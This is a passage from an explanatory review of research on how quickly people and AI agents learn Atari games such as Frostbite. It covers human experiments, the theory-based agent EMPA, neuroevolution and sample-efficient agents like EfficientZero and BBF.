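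Botvinick and colleagues also applied the criticism about needing too much training to Lake and colleagues' own work. Besides Frostbite, the 2016 article had a second challenge, which was to learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Lake's program for this, Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as a sequence of pen strokes. After training on only five alphabets, it recognised new characters as well as people, who made errors 4% of the time, while convolutional networks with the same training made errors 23% of the time. But its designers had built in the idea of pen strokes, which they knew from a lifetime of writing. In Botvinick and colleagues' view, the program depends on its designers' training, which isn't counted. They preferred a neural network, also from DeepMind, that could produce new versions of a character after seeing it once and, unlike the pen-stroke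 program, could also work on photographs of faces without any change to its design.

This argument weakens comparisons of learning speed in general, because any program can appear to learn quickly if its designers build in enough knowledge. A 2008 program showed this when it mastered part of Pitfall with a ready-made object detector. But the argument doesn't remove the gap in Frostbite, since the people in that comparison had learned what they knew for themselves.

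Botvinick and colleagues also approved of building in knowledge if it was very general, such as the reuse of filters in convolutional networks. Researchers had recently built in similarly general knowledge of objects and the relations between them, and the resulting networks could predict the motion of more objects than they had trained on. The group argued too that a learned model can suit its purpose better than one designed to be accurate. Newton's laws are accurate enough for everyday life but not for particle physics, and an agent likewise needs only as much detail as its tasks require.

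On DQN, they thought it too early to give model-free learning a supporting role. They pointed to better replay, better exploration and methods that store successful experiences for direct reuse, all of which had cut the amount of play needed since 2015. The learning curves in the journal article show that much improvement was still needed, but the commentary was right that the amount of play needed was falling quickly. In another commentary, Oudeyer also argued for learners that develop on their own, and stressed curiosity, learning from other people and having a body. Curiosity is directly relevant to the eleven goals because people often invent such goals unprompted.

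Lake and his three co-authors replied to the commentaries in the same journal. They observed that the critics mostly liked the ingredients but disagreed about where those ingredients come from and what form they take. Rather than take a side in the nature-nurture debate, they preferred to look for ways around it. They had already conceded that some of the structure built into the handwriting program is structure a person might have learned, and that a human-like system should eventually learn it too. Botvinick and colleagues thought the two groups might be on "slowly converging paths".

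Researchers still disagreed about what training can achieve. Some deep learning researchers hoped that enough data, varied tasks and computing power would give a network the knowledge that evolution and childhood give people. Lake and colleagues thought this worth exploring but were not sure it was realistic. Evolution changes the brain's structure as well as the strength of its connections, whereas training adjusts only the weights of a network whose structure researchers have already chosen. Lake and colleagues suspected that a network with a fixed structure might not gain this knowledge from any amount of data.

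## Why do people learn a new game in minutes?

Lake and colleagues' evidence for how fast people learn was the play of two co-authors, Ullman and Tenenbaum. Tenenbaum and a third co-author, Samuel Gershman, soon worked on a larger test with players who had no stake in the result. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each of them an Atari game they had not played before. They paid each player $2 for at least 15 minutes of play, and up to $2 more for high scores. They told the players to use the arrow keys and the space bar and to work out the rest themselves.

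Frostbite had 71 players, Venture 18, and Amidar and Stargunner 19 each. People end up ahead of Double DQN at Frostbite and Venture but behind it at Amidar and Stargunner, so the choice of games did not favour either side.

### The first fifteen minutes

People scored above random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, they reached the average score of DeepMind's tester, who had practised for two hours, within their 15 minutes of play, and in the fourth, Amidar, they were approaching it. In every game, they took only a few minutes to pass the score Double DQN reached after 115 hours of play, and in Frostbite and Venture they also beat its score after 920 hours.

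These learning curves somewhat overstate how well people played. Each point shows the highest score a person had reached so far, and someone who has several tries at a game with variable scores will probably have one good one. The tester's score is an average over about 20 games. People averaged only 356 points in their first game of Frostbite, against the tester's 4,335. But that was still about as good as DQN, which averaged a little over 300 points after 38 days of training.

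Tsividis and colleagues also thought it unfair to compare a person's first minutes with a network's first hours, because the network has to learn to see as well as to play. So they compared how fast people and Double DQN improved from the same score. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), a later study in the same line of work, summarizes their finding that people learned orders of magnitude faster even at matched levels of performance. This comparison allows for the network's slow start but not for what people already know. A person with 500 points in Frostbite still has knowledge of ice, water and video games that a network with the same score lacks.

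### Manuals, videos and blurred birds

Tsividis and colleagues doubted that knowledge of particular things, such as keys or birds, explained much of how quickly people learn, and expected general knowledge to explain more. They thought people assume that the world consists of objects whose properties they can discover, explore those objects, and quickly build a model of the game that they can use to plan.

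To test this, they changed what newcomers to Frostbite saw or knew. One group played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred, but could still recognise the water, ice floes and igloo. Another group first watched a video, less than a minute and a half long, of someone else's game that had scored higher than 79% of the games in the first experiment. A third group read the original manual and answered a few questions to check that they had understood it. The table gives the average score in each group's first game, with the range in which the true average probably lies (the 95% confidence interval).

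| Group | Players | Average first game | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal game | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a video | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring made no detectable difference, but the intervals are wide, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Tsividis and colleagues point out that knowing what a bird is helps little in Frostbite. A real bird might be food or might attack, but it is unlikely to push a man into the sea, as the geese in the game do. Players have to learn what the birds do by encountering them.

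The video and the manual gave players a head start worth about five minutes of ordinary play. Someone who has watched a video might simply copy the expert, but a manual describes the objects and the aim of the game and contains no play to copy. Tsividis and colleagues took the manual's success as a hint that people used it to build a model of the game. That is a reasonable reading, although a player could also turn the manual's sentence about white ice into a simple habit without modelling anything else.

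Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) discussed learning from others in *Avoiding frostbite*, their commentary on Lake and colleagues. They argued that language lets people learn abstract facts they cannot observe, and that knowledge passed on this way can grow over generations beyond what anyone could learn in a lifetime.

DQN could not use a manual or a video, so everything it learned about Frostbite came from its own 924 hours of play. A person who reads one page of a manual learns from someone else's experience as well as their own.

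### Hiding what players know

If people learn games quickly because of prior knowledge, they should learn more slowly when they can't use it. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a game designed to resemble Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs ladders and crosses platforms to fetch a key and take it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Touching either, or falling off the lowest platform, restarts the game. The game keeps no score and gives a reward only at the end.

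The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, then redrew the game several times. The layout, the rules and the shortest route stayed the same, but each version hid or contradicted something that players might rely on. For each version they recruited 120 new people online, told them nothing about the goal, and gave them up to 30 minutes.

| What the version changed | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different states visited |
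| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes and enemies look like ice cream and coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space has textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
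| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People had worked out what to do from the pictures, but a learner like DQN can learn this only from rewards.

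General knowledge mattered more than specific knowledge. Players took about two and a half minutes longer when they could not tell that a key was a key. They took almost six minutes longer when they could not tell which patches of the screen were objects, because they could no longer pick out places worth exploring. Dubey and colleagues noticed that the order of importance roughly follows the order in which children acquire this knowledge. Infants perceive separate objects from about two months, group things by likeness at three to five months, and recognise particular objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. The match is suggestive, but the evidence comes from one game and a handful of versions of it.

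Blurring the animals in Frostbite had made no difference, so the two studies seem to disagree about how much specific knowledge helps. Differences between the games explain most of this. Keys and doors have a conventional meaning in video games, but a goose that pushes people into water does not, and players of the blurred Frostbite could still see an igloo.

When the researchers hid all the visual cues, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing, so the average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. Turning the whole picture on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to only about three minutes.

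Hiding cues also made the pictures busier, which might slow any learner. Dubey and colleagues tested this with a learning program that received a bonus for curiosity. It played a smaller version of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long. Dubey and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the program's convolutional layers, which reuse the same filters across the image.

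The smaller game also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap between people and the program visual knowledge explains. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs, and another forty who played it with uninformative textures needed about 6,500. The program needed about 4 million either way, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the normal game and about 600 times as many as they needed in the disguised one. Even if hiding all the cues slowed people 11-fold, as it did in the larger game, the program would still need about 120 times as many inputs. The rest of the gap must come from knowledge that the disguises left alone, such as how things fall, what arrow keys do and the fact that games have goals, or from a better way of learning. Dubey and colleagues' experiments can't separate these two explanations. When the researchers also reversed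 gravity and scrambled the keys in the larger game, they found it extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the researchers had hidden rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

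### EMPA: building the knowledge in

Researchers can't easily take away all the knowledge that people bring to games, but they can give such knowledge to a machine. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with a program called the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, or EMPA. In their approach, theory-based reinforcement learning, a "theory" is a causal model of a game's objects, how they move, what happens when they touch, and the game's goals. EMPA assumes from the start that every game has a theory of this form and has to learn which one is true.

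EMPA writes its theories in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small programming language for simple games on a grid. A description has three parts. For a game with a key and a door, it might contain rules like these, put into words:

- **Objects:** blue is the player; green moves at random; orange and white stay still.
- **Interactions:** if blue touches green, green destroys blue; if blue touches orange, blue picks it up; blue can remove white only while carrying an orange.
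- **Endings:** the player loses when no blue is left and wins when no white is left.

A description of this kind is a complete program, so EMPA can run it to predict the result of any move. With only ten kinds of object, EMPA's version of the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ such descriptions.

To choose between descriptions, EMPA uses Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change the probability of a theory:

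p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a description, s is the sequence of situations so far, a is the sequence of the agent's actions, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability of the description before any play. EMPA sets this equal for all descriptions, so their ranking depends on how well each one predicts what happened. For contacts between objects, if a description accounts for everything that happened at a given moment, and everything it predicted did happen, it gets a probability of 1 − ε for that moment, where ε is a small number. Otherwise it gets ε.

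Suppose ε is 0.01, and blue touches orange and picks it up. A description in which orange is something to pick up gets a probability of 0.99, and one in which orange kills gets 0.01. This one contact makes the correct rule 99 times as probable as the other. EMPA can learn from one event because it assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. When an event contradicts a rule, EMPA looks for a condition that explains the change. For example, a door that blocked the player before might now open because the player is carrying a key.

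EMPA also uses this assumption to choose what to try next. It learns most from seeing two kinds of object touch for the first time, so it makes that a goal. A game with six kinds of object has only 15 different pairs. After the player picks something up, EMPA tests the player's contacts again, because a key, for example, may change what a door does. It also tries to reduce the number of each removable object to zero, in case that wins the game. DQN has no such goals, so it depends on luck for its first useful event.

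EMPA plans by running its most probable description forward and searching through the imagined results. Points are rare in these games, so it gives every imagined situation a value of its own:

value = goal reward + subgoal reward + closeness reward

If EMPA infers that collecting all the diamonds wins the game, then a board with no diamonds is the goal, one diamond fewer is a subgoal, and a step towards the nearest diamond raises the value a little. The planner skips simulated situations that contain nothing new to the search. When planning far ahead, it normally starts with a limit of 1,000 simulated situations and doubles that limit if it repeatedly fails to find a plan. EMPA plans again if the player ends up somewhere unexpected or a dangerous object nearby moves in a way it did not predict.

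### Ninety games and 300 people

Tsividis and colleagues took 17 games from a competition for game-playing programs and added 10 of their own. They then changed the rules or objects to make variants, for a total of 90 games with four to six levels each. Each of 300 people played six games, so every game had 20 players. Objects appeared as plain blocks in colours assigned at random for each player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster from its picture. This removed much of the knowledge that had helped Dubey's players but left the objects easy to pick out.

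They measured learning with one number:

learning efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. A player who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games. It was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games and less efficient on about a third, and in one game no run got past the first level. A factor of ten is a loose definition of "human-level", since a learner that takes ten times as long as a person would meet it. But Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22. Rainbow did no better on average.

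In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which opens the exit. People and EMPA could solve all five levels within 1,000 steps. Double DQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it took 250,000 steps to solve the first two and had not solved the others after a million steps. In Butterflies, Double DQN won four levels within 20,000 steps, then failed the last because the obstacles had a slightly different layout. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times in total, while Double DQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

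Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison could hardly have come out differently. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when Double DQN was still choosing nearly all its moves at random. They describe the gap as a measure of how much human-like knowledge helps, and do not present Double DQN as a serious account of human learning.

### Which parts of EMPA mattered?

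Tsividis and colleagues tested versions of EMPA with parts disabled. When they replaced its search for new contacts with random moves, it failed badly in games where a player must do several things in order before anything good happens. It could still learn rules, but it rarely encountered the events it needed to learn the important ones. Without the planner's subgoals, closeness reward or pruning of familiar situations, it could not win any level of some games, and removing several of these together worsened its performance further. The weakened versions failed about as often as Double DQN.

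So to learn quickly, EMPA needed a way to choose experiments worth trying and to break a distant goal into steps, as well as the ability to write down the right rules. None of these tests removed the description language, though, which may be the biggest help the program received.

All 90 games were written in VGDL, and EMPA searched for each game's rules in that same language, so the true description was usually among its candidates. EMPA also received a list of objects with their types, positions and contacts, whereas DQN had to extract this information from pixels. Tsividis and colleagues also specified which object was the player, what the player could shoot, and which objects were walls, though they argue that EMPA could have worked these out with more computation. They allowed EMPA up to 24 hours of computing per game. The game paused while EMPA planned but kept moving for human players.

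Botvinick and colleagues had criticised the handwriting program for this kind of hidden help. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, which builds on EMPA, lists the restriction to VGDL first among the approach's limitations. Tsividis and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether EMPA would work as well in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely. Still, EMPA shows that a learner with the right assumptions can master an unfamiliar game in a few hundred steps, so good assumptions, exploration and planning would be enough to explain people's speed. It does not show that people use the same assumptions, or how they acquired their own.

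EMPA differed from people in some ways. It reacted faster than most people and never overlooked an available action. It also kept looking for other ways to win after finding one, because it lacked the knowledge that a game nearly always has a single winning condition. Tsividis and colleagues suggested that its planner could be given new goals, such as losing as fast as possible, similar to those in the Frostbite challenge, but they left this for later work.

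### Learning from advice

EMPA couldn't read a manual, but Tessler and Goodman, two of the three people who wrote the commentary on learning from others, later worked with Tenenbaum and others on a program that could take advice. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had 120 people each play five of ten VGDL games. A third of the people learned only by playing, a third also received a message from an earlier human player, and a third also received one from an earlier computer player. After each game, everyone wrote advice for the next person.

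The program extends the Bayesian rule with a term for language:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of the game, E is the player's experience and L is the advice. The new term, P(L | T), is the probability that someone who believed T would have written that message. Advice to avoid yellow at all costs is much more likely under a theory in which yellow kills the player than under one in which yellow is harmless. Colas and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, which also wrote the program's own advice. They admit that LLaMA isn't an accurate model of how people write, but the method needs only the differences in probability between theories. Unlike EMPA, the program also starts with a preference for simple theories with few rules.

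Advice sped up learning for both people and the program, including when it passed between people and machines. It steered learners away from dangerous contacts and towards important discoveries. This fits the Frostbite results, where reading a manual helped about as much as five minutes of play. Advice may work so well between people because they already think in terms of objects and what those objects do, which a learner must do to make use of a short warning.

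### Looking for theories in the brain

Brain scans can help test whether people build such models. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023), Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues scanned people learning Atari-style games with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They found signs of theories like EMPA's in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning. When events forced a change of theory, activity related to the update appeared there and in visual areas further back, and the signs of the theory briefly grew stronger. They propose that the prefrontal cortex holds a theory that shapes predictions in the visual areas, and that a mismatch between those predictions and what the person sees triggers a revision.

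The players in that data set did not learn everything quickly. Each of the 32 played six games of nine levels, with a minute for every level. They won 75% of the levels overall, with a high of 93% in Zelda and a low of 49% in Plaque Attack.

Activity in networks like DQN also matches some brain activity. Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026), in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, scanned 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro. They fed the same screens to three trained networks and used their units' activity to predict the players' brain activity. The most advanced network, SEED, which has a memory for earlier screens and had trained on about 40 billion frames, predicted it best. SEED's layers, in order, roughly matched the stages of the brain's route from seeing to moving.

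This doesn't contradict the theory-based account, because the two studies examined different things. Haberland's players had read the instructions and practised for 35 minutes before the scan, and the games reward quick reactions more than working out rules. Their brains may have been doing something closer to what Lake and colleagues called habit. The scores are another sign of how fast people improve. The players averaged 313 in Enduro and 1,347 in Space Invaders, compared with 310 and 1,652 for DeepMind's tester after two hours of practice, although the games ran at 45 frames a second instead of 60.

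*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared data from Tomov's human players with the play of EMPA, Double DQN and eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The language models read a text list of coloured objects and their positions, and had no practice on the games. The study measured how many steps each learner took to win a level for the first time, and how far the distribution of these step counts was from the human distribution. A distance of 0 would mean a perfect match. The distance was 0.28 for the best language model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.49 for EMPA and 3.07 for Double DQN.

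EMPA was more like people once it had won a level. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, EMPA 34, and the language models between 45 and 88. The smaller models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their written reasoning had included a shorter one.

The language models' internal activity also predicted the players' brain activity about ten times as well as Double DQN's did. It also predicted brain activity better than the code for EMPA's theories, but that code leaves out EMPA's exploration and planning, so the comparison is weak evidence about EMPA as a whole. The match is also not evidence that people and language models learn in the same way. Botos and colleagues cleared the models' memory before each new moment of play, and cutting the history of earlier moments to a tenth made almost no difference. They conclude that the match reflects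 how the models represent the current situation, not how they learn or plan.

Botos and colleagues attribute most of the language models' advantage over Double DQN to the models' prior knowledge. Unlike EMPA, the models had no list of possible rules, but their instructions included general hints about games on a grid. Nobody outside the companies that trained them knows how much their training data included about games of this kind.

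## Has any later learner met the Frostbite challenge?

Later agents have outscored DeepMind's human tester at Frostbite, and some now play it better after two hours of practice than DQN did after 924 hours. They still learn it more slowly than people do. Lake and colleagues also wanted a player that could use its knowledge of the game for other purposes, and researchers have hardly tested any agent on that.

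### How hard is Frostbite?

A much cruder method than Q-learning passed the tester's score in the year the journal version of the challenge appeared. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) evolved networks with the same layers as the 2015 DQN. They started with about 1,000 networks with random weights and let each one play. The highest scorers became parents. The next generation consisted of the best network, unchanged, and copies of parents with a little random noise added to their weights. Each run continued until its networks had played a billion frames in total, or about 4,600 hours of play.

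Evolution scored a median of 4,536 points over five runs at Frostbite, slightly above the tester's 4,335, and longer runs of six billion frames raised the median to 6,220. It needed only three generations to pass DQN's score of 797. That score comes from a later test; in the 2015 test, DQN scored a little over 300.

Such and colleagues also tried random search to find out how much evolution had contributed. This method generates networks with random weights, tests each one on the game and keeps the best, without adjusting any weights.

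| Method | Frames per run | Frostbite | Seaquest | Assault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 200 million | 797 | 5,861 | 4,280 |
| Random search | 1 billion | 1,164 | 503 | 649 |
| Evolution | 1 billion | 4,536 | 798 | 714 |
| Evolution, longer run | 6 billion | 6,220 | 850 | 814 |

Random search beat DQN at Frostbite, and one of the networks it found played surprisingly well. The network jumped down the four rows of ice and back up three times, avoiding the animals, until the igloo was complete, and then went straight in. On the next level it did the same and also caught fish. It scored 3,620 without any training, slightly more than Ullman had scored after five minutes of practice. In 200 further games, each starting after up to 30 idle moves, its median score was 3,170. Such and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had not just hit on a lucky sequence of moves. This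 is weak evidence, because idle moves at the start do not stop a program like the Brute.

A network with random weights responds to similar screens in the same way throughout a game, so it may keep jumping in one direction long enough to cross the river. DQN's random moves are independent of one another and seldom add up to a crossing. Such and colleagues suggest this consistency may be one reason evolution explores well. Evolution also selects networks by their real score over a whole game, whereas DQN learns from clipped and discounted rewards.

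A Frostbite score is therefore poor evidence of ability. The table would rank the methods very differently if Lake and colleagues had chosen Seaquest, where DQN scored more than seven times as much as evolution. Frostbite also favoured evolution, since Such and colleagues had included it as one of five games that suited an earlier evolutionary method. They concluded that some games may look hard only because the leading agents play them badly. Evolution's results also vary widely between runs. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same simple evolutionary method three times on Q\*bert, the final players averaged about 263,000, 17,000 and 5,000 points, and the highest score came from exploiting a bug in the game.

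The reinforcement learning agent Agent57 also beat the tester's score, but it took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. *GDI* (2021) contrasts such figures with the few years, or even months, a person can take to reach a world record. Agent57's successor, MEME, needed about 75 days of play. Lake and colleagues' 2016 objection therefore still applied to the high-scoring agents.

### Two hours of play

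Most researchers who wanted to test quick learning adopted Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced along with their agent SimPLe. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At four frames per decision, that is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, which is close to the two hours of practice that DeepMind's tester had. DQN trained on 500 times as many frames. The 26 games include Frostbite but not games that require elaborate exploration or a long memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

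The table shows the agents that did most to raise the scores, along with some recent ones. SimPLe's figures come from Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), those for the next four agents from Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues' *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), and those for the last five from Peng, Li and colleagues' *From Observations to Events* (2026). The table gives the mean, median and interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores. The interquartile mean pools the runs from all the games and averages the middle half, so a few games with very high scores, such as Breakout, can't dominate it.

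| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Frostbite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPLe | model-based | 44% | 14% | not given | 255 |
| SPR | model-free | 62% | 40% | 34% | 1,171 |
| EfficientZero | model-based | 195% | 112% | 102% | 296 |
| SR-SPR | model-free | 127% | 69% | 63% | 2,585 |
| BBF | model-free | 225% | 92% | 105% | 2,385 |
| DreamerV3 | model-based | 115% | 58% | 52% | 252 |
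| DIAMOND | model-based | 146% | 37% | 64% | 274 |
| HarmonyDream | model-based | 120% | 63% | 56% | 1,938 |
| Simulus | model-based | 161% | 74% | 91% | 264 |
| EASimulus | model-based | 182% | 77% | 100% | 580 |
| Human tester | | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4,335 |

SimPLe needed less play because it learned a simulator. One network learned to predict the next pictures and rewards from recent pictures and the chosen joystick command, and the agent practised inside these predictions. This worked, but in half of the games the agent reached 14% or less of the tester's level. Other researchers soon showed that a carefully adjusted Rainbow could do about as well without a simulator.

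### Searching with a learned model

EfficientZero, from Ye and colleagues, was the first agent to outscore the tester on both the mean and the median after two hours. It built on DeepMind's MuZero. EfficientZero turns the current screen into a list of numbers, and its model predicts how each possible move would change that list. Before acting, the program uses the model to try out many lines of play, going deeper into the promising ones, and prefers the first move that it tried most often. It values a line of k moves like this:

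value = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv

Here r₁ to rₖ are the predicted rewards for the k moves, and v is the network's estimate of everything that follows.

With only two hours of play, MuZero reached a median score of just 23%. Ye and colleagues traced this to three problems. One was that MuZero's model learned only from rewards, values and the choices its search had made, which give very little information when points are rare. EfficientZero also compares the list of numbers it predicts for the next screen with the list it gets from the real one. This gives it hundreds of corrections at every moment, even when it scores no points.

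It is also hard to predict exactly when a reward will come. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, a lost point is clearly coming, but it is hard to tell on which frame. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total of all the reward terms in the formula instead of each reward separately. Rewards in old recordings also reflect an older and worse way of playing, so EfficientZero takes fewer rewards from an older recording and runs a fresh search from the point where those rewards end.

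Removing the comparison with the real next screen cut the mean from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%. Removing either of the other two parts instead cut the mean to just under 150%.

Other model-based agents also practised on imagined play, as SimPLe did, but improved its quality or generated it with less computation. DreamerV3 practises on compressed descriptions of the screen. Burchi and Timofte (2025) explain in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* that this can lose small details that matter to the player. DIAMOND avoids this loss by generating full pictures, starting each one from random noise and cleaning it up in as few as three steps. But its agent takes longer to learn from full pictures.

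EASimulus, which Peng and colleagues built on Simulus, also predicts events. In images, these are pixel changes that the pixels' recent history would not suggest, such as those caused by the moving ball in Breakout. Adding event prediction raised the Breakout score from 153 to 237 and the Frostbite score from 264 to 580. Peng and colleagues describe EASimulus as the first model-based agent with a superhuman interquartile mean, but their comparison left out agents that search before each move. One of these, EfficientZero, had passed that mark in 2021. Its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), was still the best on Atari 100k a year later, according to Burchi and Timofte.

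### Learning more from each moment

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") reached a similar level without a simulator to practise in. It is a distant descendant of DQN that uses a much larger network and trains it far more intensively on the same two hours of play. BBF adjusts its weights eight times per decision, compared with once every four decisions for DQN. With batches of 32, it uses each stored moment about 256 times on average, compared with about eight for DQN.

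Training this hard on so little play normally makes a network fit its early experience so closely that it cannot learn properly from later play. After every 40,000 updates, BBF therefore resets its last layers to random weights and moves its convolutional layers halfway towards random ones. It keeps its memory of past play, so the network can quickly relearn what it lost. SR-SPR, the agent that BBF modifies, did the same more gently.

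BBF calculates its targets with the same sum as EfficientZero's search, but with real rewards from memory for r₁ to rₖ. After each reset, k starts at 10, so one update can pass credit for a reward back ten decisions, compared with one in DQN. This helps most while the network's own estimates are still very poor. Over the next 10,000 updates k shrinks to 3, because a long stretch of old play becomes a poorer guide to what the improved agent would do. The discount rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period, so the agent gradually gives more weight to distant rewards.

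BBF beats SR-SPR because of its larger network and the changes that make such a network usable with so little play. Harder training does not explain the gap, since BBF's interquartile mean was always about 45 percentage points higher when the two agents made the same number of updates per decision. BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width. SR-SPR's scores collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its network, so size alone does not help. BBF copes partly because a penalty keeps its weights small. It also learns to predict its own internal description of later screens, much as EfficientZero does, and its results dropped substantially without this. The resemblance suggests that both agents need something to learn from when no points arrive. BBF needs far less computing power, using half of one large graphics processor for ten hours per game, while EfficientZero used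 four graphics processors and about 512 ordinary processor cores for eight and a half hours.

Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether they had fitted BBF to the 26 benchmark games, a criticism also made of DQN. They ran it on 29 other Atari games and added sticky actions, which made no significant difference. The new games were considerably harder for BBF, but also harder for DQN, and on both sets BBF roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much play. This is good evidence that BBF's faster learning carries over to other Atari games.

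The newest result comes from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026). Its agent trains five BBF networks together and uses the average of their estimates in its targets, so that random errors partly cancel. With two updates per decision, its interquartile mean was 96%, compared with 84% for a single BBF network and 72% for one network enlarged to roughly the size of all five. The five networks took about eight times as much computing as one. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not have the computing power to run either agent at eight updates per decision, where the original BBF had reached 105%. Their agent therefore improved on BBF at the same number of updates per decision but did not set a new record.

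### What the averages hide

EfficientZero beat the human tester on average across games but scored only 296 at Frostbite, about 5% of the tester's level on the human-normalised scale. SimPLe, DreamerV3, DIAMOND and Simulus all scored between 250 and 275, so like the 2015 DQN they probably seldom got far beyond the first igloo. SR-SPR did best, at 59% of the tester's level, followed by BBF at 54%.

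This result is awkward for Lake and colleagues, who expected learners with a model of the game to have the advantage. But the models in these agents predict only a short way ahead. The agent that Burchi and Timofte built practises on imagined sequences of 15 decisions, which is one second of play. EfficientZero trains its model on predictions up to five decisions ahead, a third of a second. Building an igloo takes many times longer than either, so beyond that the agents rely on a learned estimate of future points, as DQN does. This is very different from planning a route across the ice through a series of sub-goals. Model-based agents don't always fail at Frostbite, though, since HarmonyDream scored 1,938.

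Small differences in the Frostbite column also don't mean much. SPR's published average was 1,822, but it averaged 1,171 when later researchers ran it 100 times. DrQ, a model-free agent, scored 331 in one comparison and 1,014 in a version with slightly different hyperparameters. EfficientZero's figure comes from three runs, Peng and colleagues' figures from five, and BBF's from 50. *NASDAQ* (2026) shows how imprecise an average of five runs can be. In its tests, SPR averaged 180 points at Bank Heist, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432. Even the summary figures vary a little. When *MINT* (2026) recalculated BBF's results from the 50 published runs per game, the median was 88% rather than 92%.

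After two hours of play, the best of these agents averages about 2,600 points at Frostbite, while people's best scores in Tsividis and colleagues' experiment reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The gap is now hours against minutes, down from several hundred hours against minutes in 2016. In games like Breakout, agents have closed the gap. Across the 26 games, BBF beat the tester in 12 and EfficientZero in 14. Schwarzer and colleagues noted in 2023 that no agent had reached the tester's level in all 26 without far more than two hours of play.

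### Minutes instead of hours

Two hours is generous if the aim is to learn like a person. A survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked when machines would reach two stricter milestones, beating human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play and matching a novice on any new computer game within 10 minutes.

Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 decisions, less than a fifth of what Atari 100k allows. With the full Atari 100k budget, BBF outscored the tester in just under half of the 26 games. Novices are easier to match, since newcomers to Frostbite averaged only 356 points in their first game, so an agent might reach the 20-minute milestone without being nearly as good as the tester. Schwarzer and colleagues proposed comparing agents after 20,000 decisions, close to the 18,000 in 20 minutes, but they compared BBF with other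 programs. Nobody seems to have compared such an agent with novices who had the same 20 minutes.

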